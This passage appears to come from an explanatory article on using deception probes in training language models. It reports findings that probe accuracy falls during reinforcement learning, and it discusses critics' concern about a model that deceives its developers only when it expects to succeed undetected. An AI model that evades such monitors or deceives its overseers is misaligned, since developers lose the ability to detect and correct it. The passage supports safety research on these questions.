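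According to the same post, Taufeeque and colleagues found that combining stronger probe penalties with stronger penalties for departing from the original model made honest behaviour substantially more likely in all four models they studied. They also found that during ordinary reinforcement learning with no probe involved, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, though a new probe trained on the task itself still scored 1.00. Training with Wehner and Fritz's text classifier also left probes less accurate than training with probes did. The critics' plan to keep internals out of training as an untouched test doesn't guarantee that an old probe will keep working, and auditors may need new labelled examples either way.

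These experiments can't settle the dispute, because researchers could check the behaviour in each one without a probe, by running an exact checker, grading the answers or looking up the facts. The critics worry most about behaviour that outputs don't reveal, such as that of a model that deceives its developers only when it expects to succeed. A test that distinguishes such a model from an honest one would have to create situations where honesty and undetected deception lead to different actions, without the model knowing it was being tested.

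The objection is weaker against a coin loss. Byrnes accepts that there is no sharp distinction between a probe and an auxiliary output head, but training on them can have opposite effects. A penalty on detected deception rewards the model for a low reading, whereas a coin loss rewards the agent for making the coin easy to decode from its representations. The experimenter can also move the coin and watch where the agent goes.
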